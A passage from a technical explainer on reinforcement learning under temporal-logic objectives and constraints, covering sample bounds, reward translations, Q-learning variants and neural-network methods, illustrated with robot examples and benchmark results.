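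In experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer samples. In one test, a version of the game Pacman, the agent had to find food and avoid a ghost for ever. In theory, the algorithm needed about 350 samples per pair just to find the accepting MECs, but it found a good policy with 11. This doesn't mean 11 samples are enough in general, since more than half the time they would miss a transition that has a 5% probability. The test runs also lasted at most 100 steps, so they show little about whether the policy would avoid the ghost for ever.

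The comparison method, from the earlier paper *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, rewards the learner only when it satisfies the formula. In Pacman, the new algorithm's probability of satisfying the formula approached 1 much faster, even when the older method also received hand-made rewards for partial progress. In the other test, a car had to reach a flag on a hill, and the experimenters divided its continuous positions and speeds into a finite grid. The older method failed to learn this task without the extra rewards but did fairly well with them.

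The new algorithm's policies can be very slow. In the office and coffee-room example, random movement satisfies the formula with probability 1 but may take exponentially long to complete one round. Voloshin and colleagues suggest adding a time limit to the formula, or a cost that favours quick returns. Because the formula takes priority over the cost, changing the cost can't lower the satisfaction probability.

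### How few samples are enough?

Wagner and colleagues give a much smaller bound for their problem with one set of states to keep visiting as the objective and another as the constraint. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair, where ε is the permitted error in both probabilities. The other two numbers describe the MDP:

- p is a lower bound on the probability of any transition inside a MEC, meaning one between two of its states by one of its own actions.
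- B is an upper bound on the transient time, the expected number of steps before a policy settles into states that it keeps revisiting. Only deterministic memoryless policies count, since one that leaves a place with a tiny probability could take arbitrarily long.

The jammed door and the ditch show why the bound depends on both p and B. Opening the door is a transition inside a MEC, so p is small if the door rarely opens. The fall leads out of the workshop and dock. If falls are rare, a robot that keeps making trips takes a long time to fall, so B is large. The table applies the formula to the original robot, starting in the hall, with ε = 0.05.

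| Change to the robot | p | B | 1/p + B/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leave" ends in the ditch 1% of the time | 1 | 200 | about 80,000 |
| "leave" works 0.1% of the time and otherwise has no effect | 0.001 | 1 | 1,400 |

The ε² comes from estimating the probabilities. If the hall's left-hand door leads to the quarry 30% of the time, a learner needs about 8,000 attempts to estimate that probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and four times as many to halve the error.

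The algorithm first draws a graph of all the transitions it has seen and finds the graph's MECs. It then solves the collapsed MDP, reusing the samples but recording only which MEC each one ended in. The learner needs to identify the MECs correctly, but it doesn't have to see every possible transition. Missing one of several connections between two states of a MEC may do no harm. After N samples per pair, the probability of getting the MECs wrong is at most

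|S|²|A| e^(−Np) + |S||A| e^(−N/B),

for |S| states and |A| actions.

No algorithm can do much better. Wagner and colleagues extend the jammed-door example to a family of larger MDPs in which B is at most 3. They show that any learner that comes within ⅛ of the optimum with probability at least ¾ on every MDP in the family needs a number of samples per pair proportional to 1/p on at least one of them. Combining this with a known lower bound for reaching targets gives 1/p + B/ε² again. If the agent only has to reach targets or avoid hazards, B/ε² samples are enough, regardless of p.

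The result covers one constraint, without rewards or time shares. Like LTL Constrained Planning, the algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any state. The policy it returns may violate the constraint by up to ε. Some slack is hard to avoid when a requirement is only just feasible. With the faulty left-hand door, the robot can satisfy GF dock with probability at most 0.7. If its owner requires exactly 0.7 and the learner's estimate is 0.69, the requirement looks impossible.

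### Learning when even the bounds are unknown

A learner that knows neither p nor B can guess them and improve its guesses. Wagner and colleagues rerun their algorithm with more samples each time, setting B to N^(1/4) and ε to N^(−1/4) when there are N samples per pair. Both errors then tend to zero with probability 1.

This guarantee holds only once N^(1/4) reaches the true transient time, which may take a very large number of samples. For the robot with the 1% ditch, it takes 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, samples per pair. The policy may be good long before that, but the learner cannot detect this.

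*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that works in stages to maximise the probability of reaching a target. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. It then looks for a policy with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, and this search may fail with probability up to 2⁻ᵏ. If the rarest transition has probability 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards.

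The policies eventually become exactly optimal. An MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 2⁻ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any policy within the permitted error must be optimal. The failure probabilities also have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. But the learner can't determine when the last failure has occurred, because neither the gap nor the smallest probability is known.

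Both methods build a model of the MDP, which can take a lot of memory. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) avoids this by adapting Q-learning, which stores one number per state-action pair. The paper's algorithm, Quasar, gives targets a value of 1 and other final states a value of 0. After each move, it shifts the number for the pair just used towards the best number available in the next state. For 1,000 states and four actions, it stores about 4,000 numbers, while a full model can have 4 million transition probabilities. On a standard set of benchmark models, a version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards found the optimal value every time and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best model-based method.

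Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks errors at every step. Quasar uses no discounting, and its convergence proof relies on the expected time until a run ends. Runs must therefore end with probability 1, which rules out end components outside the final states. The robot can work in the workshop for ever, so its MDP doesn't meet this condition as it stands.

Chang and Bansal point out that collapsing each MEC into a single state removes this problem. But the learner must first find the MECs, which requires knowing which transitions are possible. The obstacle described at the start of this section therefore returns for a general MDP with unknown probabilities.

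### Why a discounted reward can teach the wrong thing

Many methods replace the formula with a reward and then use a standard learning algorithm. Hasanbeig and colleagues presented their early version of this approach as the first model-free method for LTL, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities. It tracks the automaton's state as the agent moves, gives rewards based on the acceptance condition, and applies Q-learning. They reported that it needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing approaches.

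The weakness of such methods is the discount factor. Suppose the robot in the new building gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches a dock, and the jammed door opens with probability 0.001 per attempt.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the quick route | Value of trying the jammed door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.089 |
| 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0.4993 |
| 0.9999 | 0.49995 | 0.909 |
| none (true probability) | 0.5 | 1 |

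With γ = 0.999, the quick route still scores very slightly higher, although the jammed door is twice as likely to lead to a dock eventually. The learner chooses correctly only if γ exceeds roughly 1 − β, but β is unknown. For any fixed γ, a small enough β leads to the wrong choice.

Chang and Bansal make the same objection to later translations into rewards, which are correct only above a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, also calls existing learners with optimality guarantees impractical, because users don't know how to choose the key settings and the algorithms need too many samples.

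A better-designed discounted reward can't solve the problem in general. Alur and colleagues consider translations that may change the MDP as well as the reward, as long as the new MDP can be simulated using a simulator of the old one. They prove that no such translation for safety or reachability can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the original task. This is consistent with the limits on sampling, because PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward, and a translation that kept errors small would let learners avoid those limits.

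### Translating into average reward instead

Average reward requires no discount factor. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2024 translation by Le and colleagues that preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The reward comes from a finite-state machine that records every transition seen so far. The machine uses this record to identify end components that appear to be accepting, and it gives a reward of 1 per step while the policy follows a fixed route to an accepting state inside one of them. If a new transition appears, the machine updates its record and starts again.

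The record makes the machine very large. The original robot has six actions and four states, so there are 24 conceivable transitions and up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible records. But a program never has to list all the records, because a single run can change the record at most 24 times.

The translation must change when there is also a constraint, because with separate machines for the objective and the constraint, a run can satisfy both formulas and still earn no reward. For example, the earlier agent might be at a junction with two places that it must keep visiting. If one machine rewards only going to the first place and the other rewards only going to the second, an agent that alternates departs from the route each machine rewards, so it earns nothing.

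In the version by Wagner and colleagues, the agent has an extra action for announcing which end component it will stay in, and the two machines share this announcement. If the component is accepting for both formulas, the machines direct the agent to each accepting state in turn and both give a reward of 1 per step. An optimal policy for the new problem is then also optimal for the original one. The agent must still learn the average reward, for which no general PAC guarantee exists. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that estimates the MDP and solves a linear programme for the estimated model. With probability 1, its policies approach the optimum and their constraint violation tends to zero, but the result doesn't bound the number of samples needed to get close.

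### Learning with neural networks

Tables of states and actions don't work for robots with continuous positions and speeds, so learners use neural networks. Rare rewards are then a serious problem. A robot rewarded only for completing a round between the office and the coffee room may never complete one by chance, and so have nothing to learn from.

In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024), Shah and colleagues address this by finding cycles in the automaton that pass through an accepting state and rewarding progress along them. In the coffee-room automaton, reaching the office would then count as progress even if the robot never got to the coffee room. A variant also uses numerical measures of how close the robot is to satisfying each part of the formula. Like Voloshin and colleagues, they give the formula strict priority over the original reward, but they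 discount that reward.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) handles goals and safety separately. For each automaton state, the program lists the goals that would bring progress and the conditions the robot must not violate. One neural network estimates future reward and takes the current goals as part of its input. If the robot aims for one place and ends up at another, the program can therefore reuse the attempt as a successful trip to the second place, a technique known as hindsight experience replay.

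A second network estimates the lowest safety value the robot will reach, where a negative value means a violation. The robot chooses the most rewarding action among those with a positive estimate.

Manganaris and colleagues compared their method with two others. The Logical Options Framework learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The other method uses a reward machine with extra rewards for progress, and ends the episode after a violation. The tests used three simulated robots and five tasks. Each policy had 5 million steps of training, and the results are averages over five training runs. For a four-legged robot, the success rates were:

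| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach goal 1, then goal 2 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| reach both goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| reach a goal, always avoid a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| avoid a region until goal 1, then reach goal 2 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| alternate between two goals, always avoid a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

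The new method's advantage is clearest on the tasks with a safety rule. On the two tasks without a safety rule, the Logical Options Framework had higher success rates for a simpler robot that moves as a single point, with 98.8% against the new method's 83.8% on one task and 100% against 98.8% on the other. Training could also be unreliable. On the fourth task, the point robot succeeded 60% of the time with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which matches three training runs that always succeeded and two that always failed.

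For the alternating task, a test counted as a success if the robot completed at least one round in 1,000 steps without a violation. This is a much weaker requirement than going back and forth forever.

Performance depended heavily on both new components. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest-safety estimate with an ordinary bound on discounted cost, success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four bounds they tried. They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three goals in a storage cabinet without hitting the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on a real arm.

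The convergence proof covers only finite MDPs, not neural networks with continuous states, so the only evidence for these robots is the test results. The constraint in the proof requires only that the expected lowest safety value be positive, so when outcomes are random, a policy can satisfy it and still be unsafe in some runs. If 90% of runs have a lowest value of 0.2 and the other 10% have −1, the average is 0.08, which satisfies the constraint even though one run in ten is unsafe. The method also requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it can't handle a formula such as FG ¬dock.

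### Improving one action at a time

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) starts from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. For example, a home-care robot should finish its tasks quickly but also respect its client's privacy and habits. The algorithm maximises discounted reward subject to a bound such as "reach the goal without entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85". Despite the title, it uses the true transition probabilities, so it plans with them instead of learning them.

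The algorithm starts with a deterministic memoryless policy that satisfies the bound. It visits the states one by one and switches to an action that yields more reward if that action passes a test of the constraint. Without random exploration, it is meant to stop at a local optimum, where no permitted change to a single state's action would raise the reward.

Makarova and Abbas compared the algorithm's results with a search through every policy on two MDPs small enough to make that search easy. On the first, with four states, the algorithm found the best policy for both constraints they tried. On the second, a six-state grid, it got stuck at a local optimum both times. Choosing some actions at random helped it escape, but for the harder constraint it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs, a modest result for such a small problem.

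The test for a new action also seems to have a gap, because it calculates the probability of success as if the agent took the new action once and then returned to the old policy. Suppose the original robot starts in the workshop and must reach the dock with probability at least 0.9. Its first policy is to leave at once, which succeeds with probability 1. Working for one step and then leaving also succeeds with probability 1, so "work" passes the test, and it earns more reward. But the policy is memoryless, so after the switch the robot works at every step and never reaches the dock. Recalculating the probability for the whole changed policy before accepting it would prevent this.
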